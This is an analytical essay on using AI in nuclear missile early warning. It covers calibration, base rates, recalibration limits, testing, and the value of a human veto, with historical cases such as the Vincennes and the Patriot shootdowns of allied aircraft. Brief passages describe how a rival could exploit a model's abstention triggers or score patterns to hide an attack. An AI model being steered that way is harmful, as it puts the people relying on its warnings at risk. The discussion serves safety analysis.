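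American missile warning already sets some of its tolerances for error separately from its sensors. The 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyses requires warning of an attack on North America to be unambiguous. For short-range missiles fired at forces in a war zone, it prioritizes speed, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". The same satellites provide both kinds of warning. In the war-zone system, the instruction classes an unreported missile as "mission failure", while a false report requires a cancellation message and a call to correct it. The instruction therefore ranks a miss as the worse error, but it doesn't give the number that the fourth step needs.

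### A loss that rewards the true probability

The Brier score is a simple proper scoring rule that squares the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0. The table applies it to the running example, where the true chance of attack after an alarm is 9%.

| Reported probability | Penalty if there is an attack | Penalty if there is none | Average penalty |
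|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 9% | 0.828 | 0.008 | 0.082 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 91% | 0.008 | 0.828 | 0.754 |

Reporting 9% gives the lowest average penalty, because reporting q when the true probability is p adds (q − p)² to the average, as *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) shows. Brier noted that nobody could "game" the score, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). If the penalty were the gap between the report and the outcome instead of the square of that gap, a model would do best by reporting 0% here. Ordinary cross-entropy also gives the lowest average penalty for reporting the true probability, but weighting misses 99 to 1 moves the best report to 91%.

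When attacks are very rare, even a proper score is easy to misread. *Calibration in Context* (2026) expresses the average score as miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the model separates the cases), plus the uncertainty that would remain if the model always reported the base rate. In the running example, always reporting "1 in 10,000" gives a Brier score of 0.0001. If the detector correctly reports 9% after an alarm and about one in a million otherwise, it scores 0.000091. That is only 9% better than always reporting the base rate, even though the detector catches 99 of every 100 attacks. If it reports 91% after each alarm, its score is about 0.0008, roughly eight times worse than always reporting the base rate.

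Cross-entropy gives the calibrated detector more credit, with a loss about two thirds lower than that from always reporting the base rate. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) helps explain the difference by writing a proper score as a weighted sum of the losses at every possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those up to 2%, where a military that fears misses is likely to act, get only 2% of the weight. Cross-entropy gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) propose a version of cross-entropy for medicine that averages only over the base rates a clinic might plausibly face. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked contractors for alerts with confidence scores. Buyers of warning systems who do this could also require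 a score like the medical one, averaged over the base rates they might plausibly face.

### Correcting the scores after training

Even a proper scoring rule can leave a model miscalibrated, so developers fit a correction curve to cases held out of training.

Platt scaling fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

log-odds of the corrected probability = a × log-odds of the score + b

A computer chooses the values of a and b that give the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out cases. Changing b multiplies all the odds by the same factor. With a = 1 and b = −4.6, the formula divides the odds by 99, which undoes a 99-to-1 training weight. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which corrects overconfidence. Temperature scaling, a common variant for neural networks, adjusts only a.

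Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the held-out cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of real events falls as the score rises, until the share no longer falls. Suppose three equal groups, in order of rising score, contain real missiles in 1%, 6% and 4% of cases. The method merges the last two and gives both 5%. It can follow any rising curve but needs more data than Platt scaling.

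Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared five recalibration methods on hate speech detection, using six models and 14 datasets. Isotonic regression improved decisions the most and ran at least ten times faster than the others. They also proved that correcting the score and then applying the threshold implied by the costs gives the best possible decisions from that score alone. This proof is the main theoretical support for the design. In experiments, Autor and colleagues found that models trained with an unweighted loss often learn more as well.

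*Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tests civilian alarm software that uses wearable motion sensors to detect when a patient gets out of bed. Over 7,978 windows of sensor data, the average predicted probability of a bed exit was 2.01%, and the actual share of bed exits was 2.12%. Raising the alarm threshold from 20% to 70% would reduce false alarms from 4.0 to 0.7 an hour, but the share of bed exits caught would fall from 94.1% to 87.0%. A hospital could make this change without retraining the model because the threshold is set separately from the probabilities. Few windows received middling probabilities, so calibration in that range is harder to judge.

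### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration can only correct averages. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 windows a 2% chance of attack. The true chance is 0.1% in the half where the satellite has a poor view and 3.9% in the other half. The average is right, but no recalibration curve can separate the two halves because all the windows have the same score. A commander with a 1% threshold will respond to all 1,000, although responding to the 500 with a 0.1% chance does more harm than good.

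Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this grouping loss, and show that it harms decisions most near the threshold. If a score of 40% covered some windows with a true probability of 30% and others with 50%, the commander would still respond to all of them, because both are above the threshold. In their experiments, common measures of calibration error barely predicted how much recalibration would improve decisions, because many errors didn't affect any decision. Retraining the model's last layer, or training another model on top of it, improved decisions further, but one of these methods took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Buyers should therefore ask how accurate the system is near the thresholds they plan to use, separately for different satellites, regions and types of missile.

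### Leaving the base rate to the commander

Recalibration also cannot supply the base rate of nuclear attacks. Isotonic regression fitted to real cases, none of them a nuclear attack, would map every score to 0%. In simulated data, the developers choose the share of attacks.

The model can report only a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours an attack. The user then combines this ratio with the local base rate using Bayes' rule. Flores and colleagues use an equivalent score, adjusted as if sick and healthy patients (here, attacks and quiet windows) were equally common. The alarm in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. If the base rate is one in a million, the chance of attack after the alarm is 0.1%. It is 9% at one in 10,000, 50% at one in 1,000 and 91% at one in 100.

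This keeps the political judgement outside the software, so officials can see it and argue about it. In a crisis, they can change the base rate without retraining the model. If the errors of a satellite and a radar are independent, the fusion program can also multiply the ratios from the two without counting the base rate twice.

But a frightened commander could raise the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to 91%, with no new evidence, by changing the base rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The commander may also count the same evidence twice, by raising the base rate in response to a rival's launcher movements that the model has already taken into account. A hurried reader could mistake "990" for the odds of an attack. Screens could reduce these risks by showing the probability under two or three base rates that intelligence officials set in advance, although nobody knows the correct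 rates.

The method also depends on attacks looking the same whether they are rare or common. Flores and colleagues consider this a fair assumption for many diseases, because their symptoms do not change when more people fall ill. The assumption is less safe for attacks because an attacker can change tactics.

### Graded alarms

A calibrated probability can support several thresholds at once. Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe "likelihood alarm systems", which have three or more stages, each representing a different probability that the danger is real. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, reports that earlier experiments had found that three stages could reduce the performance problems of yes-or-no alarms.

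The table shows thresholds for four responses, calculated from invented cost ratios. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio needed to justify each response in peacetime (base rate of one in 10,000) and in a crisis (one in 100).

| Response | Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Ratio needed in peacetime | Ratio needed in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call duty officers | 999 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 |
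| Start bomber engines | 99 | 1% | 101 | 1 |
| Disperse bombers | 9 | 10% | 1,111 | 11 |
| Launch missiles | 1/3 | 75% | 29,997 | 297 |

The alarm in the running example has a ratio of 990, which justifies the first two responses in peacetime. In a crisis, it passes all four thresholds, including the one for launch. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on one detector and a guessed base rate. Officials should therefore require independent confirmation as well as a high calculated probability before a launch.

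The American conference system is already a graded alarm. Hart and Goldwater explain that duty officers take part in the missile display conference, more senior officers join for a threat assessment, and the president joins for a missile attack conference. When they reported in 1980, no missile attack conference had taken place. NORAD also graded its confidence in the data. In the false alarm of 6 June 1980, it reported "no confidence" in the displays, and no further alert steps followed, according to a document released by the National Security Archive.

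### Letting the model abstain

A model could also decline to answer and pass the case to a person or another sensor. On the scale where a false alarm does harm of 1 and a miss 99, suppose that waiting for a second sensor does harm of 0.2 in a quiet window and 20 during an attack. Waiting is then the best choice when the chance of attack is between about 0.25% and 3.8%. Below that range the system should stay silent, and above it the system should sound the alarm at once.

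That calculation works only if the probability is reliable. A model should also abstain when its input looks unlike anything in its training data, because its probability may then be unreliable. Older warning systems have similar safeguards for failing equipment. Hayes reports that STRATCOM rates a type of sensor red when it covers less than 25% of the area from which a threat could come, and green at 75% or more. If the war-zone system is sending out false data, its staff can switch off the outgoing reports until they fix the fault.

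Abstaining is risky because an officer could mistake the lack of an answer for a sign that there is no attack. A rival that discovered which inputs make the model abstain could also use them to hide an attack.

### Evidence without an attack

Militaries can test nuclear weapons far more directly than they can test their ability to recognize a nuclear attack. Hayes (2026), in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes how the American services estimate the reliability of their weapon systems from repeated operational tests. The services must run enough tests each year to detect a given decline in reliability at a set level of confidence. Hayes calls the equivalent protocols for AI "opaque".

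Developers can simulate as many attacks as they want. If the model detects all of 299 simulated attacks, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks like those. The result does not cover attacks that the simulation's designers failed to imagine. Real missile tests and recent wars provide good evidence about whether a model can recognize a launch, but not about how it would perform in a massive attack with jamming, decoys and destroyed sensors.

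False alarms are easier to count, but showing that they are rare takes a long time. Suppose a system judges one window a day and runs for ten years without a false alarm. If its false-alarm rate is f, the chance of such a record is (1 − f)^3,650. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 0.08%, so we can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. But a rate of 0.08% a day still means one false alarm every three or four years. Showing with the same confidence that the system raises fewer than one a century would take about 300 years without a false alarm.

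Dividing each day into shorter windows does not help, because the record still covers the same number of years. Developers can replay old recordings to gain experience faster, but most come from peacetime. Every major software update also weakens the earlier evidence, since the new version has no record of its own.

A lack of real attacks can also make a system more likely to miss them. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* (2011) describes software that looked for clusters of emergency calls that might point to poisoned water. It had raised 85 alarms, about five a month, all of them false. Health officials found this too many, so the developers used the past alarms to design an additional filtering rule. They had no cases of real contamination to test whether the new rule would filter those out too.

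Peacetime data can still expose a large threat bias. If a calibrated system's probabilities over a year add up to five expected attacks, the chance that none occurs is under 1%. If a calibrated system twice reports a 91% chance of attack, on independent evidence, the chance that both alarms are false is also under 1%. A military therefore doesn't have to suffer an attack to discover that a system badly overstates threats. The same test cannot catch a system that understates them, because such a system predicts a quiet year.

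### Calibration when conditions change

A system that passes these tests in peacetime may fail in a crisis. If war becomes more likely, a model still calibrated to the peacetime base rate will understate the threat. If exercises and troop movements make the sensors less reliable, the model may overstate the threat. The table shows both effects on the running example's alarm, which the model continues to report as 9%.

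| Actual base rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Actual chance of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 33% |

An official who updates only the base rate will report 91% when the true figure may be 33%. Procedures can also change. Hayes notes that operators of the American war-zone system must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, but a site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis. Operators could then release more false reports just as the sensor data becomes harder to interpret.

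Researchers have measured how well calibration holds up under such changes, mostly in image recognition. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six neural networks on ordinary photographs and on 97 collections of altered or harder images. On ordinary photographs, temperature scaling cut one network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6. The benefit shrank as the images became more distorted. For a network called EVA, recalibration widened the gap by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of distortion and by 3.4 points at the highest. The newer networks had been underconfident on ordinary photographs, so a correction that raised their confidence could leave them overconfident on distorted images, where they made more mistakes.

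Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models and tested them on realistic changes, such as new medical scanners, patient populations and locations. Models that started from large pretrained networks stayed better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, also stayed better calibrated. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data worked surprisingly well, even though they increased its size by only about a tenth. But this often made calibration worse on familiar images, and with ensembles it often made calibration worse on unfamiliar images too.

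A military may therefore have to accept slightly worse probabilities in peacetime to get better ones in a crisis. These experiments cannot show how large the trade-off would be for missile warning, because a change of hospital scanner alters the data much less than a war would. Testers should also measure how confident the errors are. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes two models with identical accuracy and ranking performance. One gives a harmless case a 70% chance of being positive, and the other gives its harmless case 80%. The second error is more dangerous, but standard measures treat the models as equal. The paper proposes a measure that penalizes such confident errors and estimates how quickly they could grow as the data change.

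Rivals make the problem harder because they can choose which signals to send. A state planning a surprise attack can disguise its preparations as an exercise, while one trying to exhaust or provoke its opponent can make an exercise look like an attack. Suppose that time windows scoring 0.5% contain attacks 0.5% of the time. If a rival learns which kind of attack gets that score, it will favour that kind, and the score will become too low. Recalibration on past data cannot prevent this. Independent sensors offer some protection because a rival must deceive all of them at once.

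### Reviewing AI in nuclear systems

Since testing cannot settle these questions, some organizations want outside experts to examine the whole system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, promotes "fail-safe reviews", which look for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. The safeguards involved include coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one person can launch them, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. The United States completed one such review in 1992. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a collection of documents from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), adds that a December 2021 law required another. That review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress.

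NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for a new generation of reviews that cover AI. It warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed, or that anyone can test them adequately. It also says that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard if that person relies on AI assessments. The Federation of American Scientists proposal *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

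Reviewers of a warning model would need the training weights, the share of attacks in the training data and the source of the labels. They would also need the held-out results near each threshold and the name of the official who set it. An independent team could then retrain the model without those weights and check whether its probabilities fall. NTI points out that a state can carry out such a review without negotiating with anyone.

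## What a human veto can and cannot correct

If reviewers cannot fully test a warning system's software, its safety depends heavily on the person who reads the output. That person may hold a human veto, meaning that they must confirm the machine's report or can cancel it. The claim that biased warning systems make war more likely assumes that people will not correct the bias. An effective veto would stop the bias from having that effect, but a person can correct it only if they have information that the machine lacks and enough time to use it.

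### The veto as a second detector

A person who reviews alarms is a second detector, with their own error rates. In the running example, a million windows produce 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose an officer with independent evidence confirms 95% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. About 94 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to 48%. An officer who relies on the same evidence as the machine will often make the same mistakes. If that officer also confirms 95% of the real alarms but 80% of the false ones, the share rises only to 11%.

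The table shows both cases. Total harm counts each false alarm as 1 and each missed attack as 99.

| | No veto | Veto with independent evidence | Veto with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms acted on | 99 | 94 | 94 |
| False alarms acted on | 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| Share of those alarms that are real | 9% | 48% | 11% |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Total harm | 1,100 | 690 | 1,390 |

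Each officer wrongly rejects about five real alarms, in addition to the one attack the machine missed. The veto still reduces total harm by more than a third when the officer has independent evidence, but increases it by about a quarter when the officer has the same evidence as the machine, because that officer rejects too few false alarms to make up for the extra misses.

In this example, a veto reduces total harm only if the officer is more than about 9.8 times as likely to reject a false alarm as a real one. That threshold is the odds that an alarm is real (99 / 1,000) multiplied by the harm of a missed attack relative to that of a false alarm (99). The officer with independent evidence rejects 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones, a ratio of 18, so the veto reduces harm. The other officer rejects 20% and 5%, a ratio of only 4, so the veto increases it.

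In a crisis where one window in 100 contains an attack, the required factor rises to 990. Hardly anyone could meet that standard, so crews should start their bombers' engines without waiting for confirmation. But if launching missiles on a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the required factor for a launch is only 3.3 in the same crisis, and both officers meet it. A fallible veto can therefore be valuable before a launch even if it would do harm when applied to a precaution.

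When the machine misses an attack, the officer cannot correct the error because there is no alarm to review. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) attributes the failure to a timing error that made the system's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Engineers had already written a fix, but the people responsible did not treat it as urgent.

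An inflated score can also mislead an officer who has independent evidence and reasons correctly. Suppose the officer's own sensors favour a quiet window by 20 to 1. If the system reports a calibrated 9% chance of attack, this evidence lowers it to 0.5%, below the commander's 1% threshold. If weighted training has turned the 9% into 91%, the same evidence lowers it only to 33%. The officer will then confirm the alarm, unless they know about the inflation and correct for it.

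### How people treat a machine's advice

People can misuse a machine's advice by relying on it more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or by rejecting it even when it is more reliable than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) examines both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

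Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

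Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Some familiarity with AI may therefore make people trust it more, before further familiarity makes them trust it less. These rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on AI rather than error.

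Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
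|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer on correct AI advice, as a share of rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is closest to the calculation for a veto. The cadets accepted about 8% of the machine's mistakes, similar to the 10% of false alarms that the officer confirms in that calculation. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while that description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

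The second row probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). Some of the people they counted as rejecting correct advice may have simply kept an answer that was already correct. The researchers acknowledge that keeping an answer can reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

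The experiment may also make the human check look stronger than it would be in a warning centre. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, while an officer usually sees the machine's alarm first. The AI was also wrong about half the time, which gave participants good reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more consistently accurate warning system could therefore weaken the human check on its remaining errors.

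It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Their military training and their lessons on AI may have helped, but they were more skilled at the task to begin with, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. They also took part three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The researchers controlled for practice scores and AI background in one analysis, but say they cannot prove that training made the difference. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook a threat when the machine gives no warning. A cadet with a few seconds to judge a picture faces much less pressure than an officer who may be about to start a war.

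### Operators who stop listening

A machine that raises too many false alarms can cause its operators to miss real attacks. Cazares cites a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton on probability matching, the tendency to respond to alarms about as often as they prove real. An officer who responded at random to 9% of the running example's alarms would act on about nine of the 99 real ones. Since the machine itself misses one attack in 100, the officer and the machine together would miss about 91 of the 100.

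Operators may also silence an alarm. Cazares recounts how an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, an American warship, off Bahrain in 1987. Someone had turned off the sound of the ship's threat detector because the frequent beeps bothered him, and the radar operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared. After a train collision near Baltimore the same year, investigators found that someone had muffled a warning whistle with tape. At Los Angeles airport in 2006, controllers switched off an audible alert after a false alarm, and two days later two aircraft nearly collided.

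These cases do not show how often false alarms lead to disaster, because nobody writes about the many silenced alarms that made no difference. A human reviewer can still work well as a second check on an alarm-prone machine, as the second of Cazares's two cargo scanners does, if there are few enough alarms to examine properly.

### The airliner that the crew thought was a fighter

The attack on the Stark affected how American ships treated possible threats the following year. New rules made clear that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to fire before defending themselves. This fits Tetlock and Mellers's account of institutions that respond to a miss by lowering their threshold.

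On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by fighters. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and can guide missiles to them, recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

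The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces how the mistake spread. An operator picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, and announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. Another crew member repeatedly called out that it was descending, although his screen should have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this report on without checking his own display. Three other people supported the report, but investigators could not establish that they had reached the conclusion independently.

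The error persisted after the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer, first announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor, but the investigation found that it had been climbing inside it.

Writers have used the case to support opposite conclusions about automation, but neither account fits the official investigation. Kahn and colleagues describe it as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. An article from the Stanley Center says that Aegis misidentified the airliner and that the crew trusted it too much. In his endorsement of the investigation's report, Crowe wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The altitude data from Aegis fitted an airliner, but people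 had to decide what the aircraft was.

It was reasonable for the crew to raise their estimate of the chance of attack. They were already in a battle, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend. The altitude should have been separate evidence against an attack, but medical experts on the investigation suggested that expectation and stress had distorted how the crew perceived it. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

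Ding cites later researchers who put more of the blame on the displays. Aegis did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper. The computer may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have been correctly told that the aircraft was descending, but the information would have been about the American aircraft, not the airliner. Poor displays and strong expectations could both have contributed.

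It is uncertain whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought this one fact probably would not have settled the captain's decision, while General George Crist, who headed American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision and was also directing the fight against the gunboats.

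### The allied aircraft that Patriot called missiles

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made a different mistake by trusting the system when it was wrong. One battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the plane as a missile. About ten days later, another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The base rate made such errors likely. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, compared with nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, more than four for each real attack.

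*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the Patriot missile system fires only if a person authorizes it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode after its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

A system's operating mode alone does not determine how much control people have. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. The Army had trained operators with rote drills and encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system. Ding reports that operators and pilots already knew Patriot had trouble identifying friendly aircraft, but this knowledge did not become an effective check.

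After the Tornado was lost, commanders added a veto by ordering crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer told a battery to bring its launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the battery was still in automatic mode, so the officer had unknowingly removed the last safeguard against firing, and the system shot down the F/A-18.

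In another incident, a Patriot battery misidentified an American F-16 and locked on to it with its radar. Within minutes, the pilot mistook the friendly battery for an enemy one and destroyed it. There were no casualties.

CSET contrasts the Army's "bias towards the system" with the Navy's "bias towards the human". Either approach can fail, so telling people to trust machines more, or less, is not enough to produce an effective veto. On the Vincennes, the crew had better evidence available but did not use it. In Iraq, the added check gave the crew a chance to stop the system but no new evidence about whether the missile was real.

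A high approval rate may reflect a low confidence threshold chosen by commanders rather than blind trust in the machine. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members. Kahn and colleagues respond that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If so, a more sceptical operator who rejected its output might have been disobeying orders.

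### Choosing who can stop what

What happens by default when nobody decides in time is an important part of a veto's design. Suppose the officer with independent evidence doesn't decide in time on one alarm in five. The table compares two defaults over a million windows. The last two columns weight errors differently, so values can be compared only within each column. For precautions, a miss counts as 99 and a false alarm as 1. For launches, a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm as 3.

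| If nobody decides | Attacks missed | False alarms acted on | Total harm for precautions | Total harm for launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response stops | 25 | 80 | 2,530 | 265 |
| The response goes ahead | 5 | 280 | 770 | 845 |

Bomber engines should start unless a person cancels, while a launch should happen only if a person confirms it. The 2003 incidents show that the operator must also know which default is in force.

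Adding more people helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. If two officers like the one with independent evidence must both confirm an alarm, and their errors are unrelated, only about ten false alarms get through. The share of confirmed alarms that are real rises to 90%, but missed attacks also rise to 11. If both officers trust the same screen, the second adds almost no protection against false alarms. Several people on the Vincennes agreed about the descent, but their judgments were not independent because they were listening to one another.

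The most valuable feature of a human veto is usually access to separate sensors. In 1980, officers could check NORAD's false warning against satellites and radars that showed no missiles. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) recommends that decision-makers always be able to check an AI's conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems keep working if the AI fails. It also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This could expose an error in one training set, but the algorithms may still agree on a false attack if they all receive data from the same faulty satellite.

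Sankaran proposes an algorithm, trained on past false alarms, that would look for evidence against an alarm and build a case that no attack is under way. This could help a frightened official consider other explanations. But documented false alarms are few and their causes vary widely, so the algorithm might not recognize a new kind of fault. If it produced a case for restraint after every alarm, its output would also be little evidence of whether an attack was real.

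People need time and attention to use whatever evidence is available. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. An American general who later asked for a study of the Patriot incidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In a launch under attack, a president would have only a few minutes, so officers would need to do most of the checking before the president joined the call.

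### Promises about the launch decision

Governments have mostly promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in November 2024, and Higgins notes that France and Britain have made similar commitments. The Biden-Xi statement is a political promise rather than a treaty, and it includes no way to check whether either side is keeping it.

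An American defence law passed in December 2024 states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it.

A state could keep its promise that a human will decide whether to launch and still give its leader a badly distorted warning. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the existing warning system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". If software combined two inflated scores into a 99% chance of attack and a president ordered a launch because of it, a human would still have made the decision.

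American policy goes further than the joint statement by also calling for a human in the loop in actions critical to informing the president. But that person may lack separate sensors, enough time or any knowledge of how the developers weighted the training.

Promises about launches also don't cover smaller military actions that could start a war. In 2026, a chatbot's error led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship, and the joint statement did not apply. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources are. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

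A veto can matter just as much at the alert stage. During the 1983 Able Archer exercise, the American general Leonard Perroots saw signs that Soviet forces were going on alert and recommended against raising his own forces' readiness in response. If the Soviet Union was acting out of fear, his restraint may have stopped a chain of alerts. Sankaran quotes the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which later called Perroots's choice "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision" because he had not known how dangerous the situation might be.
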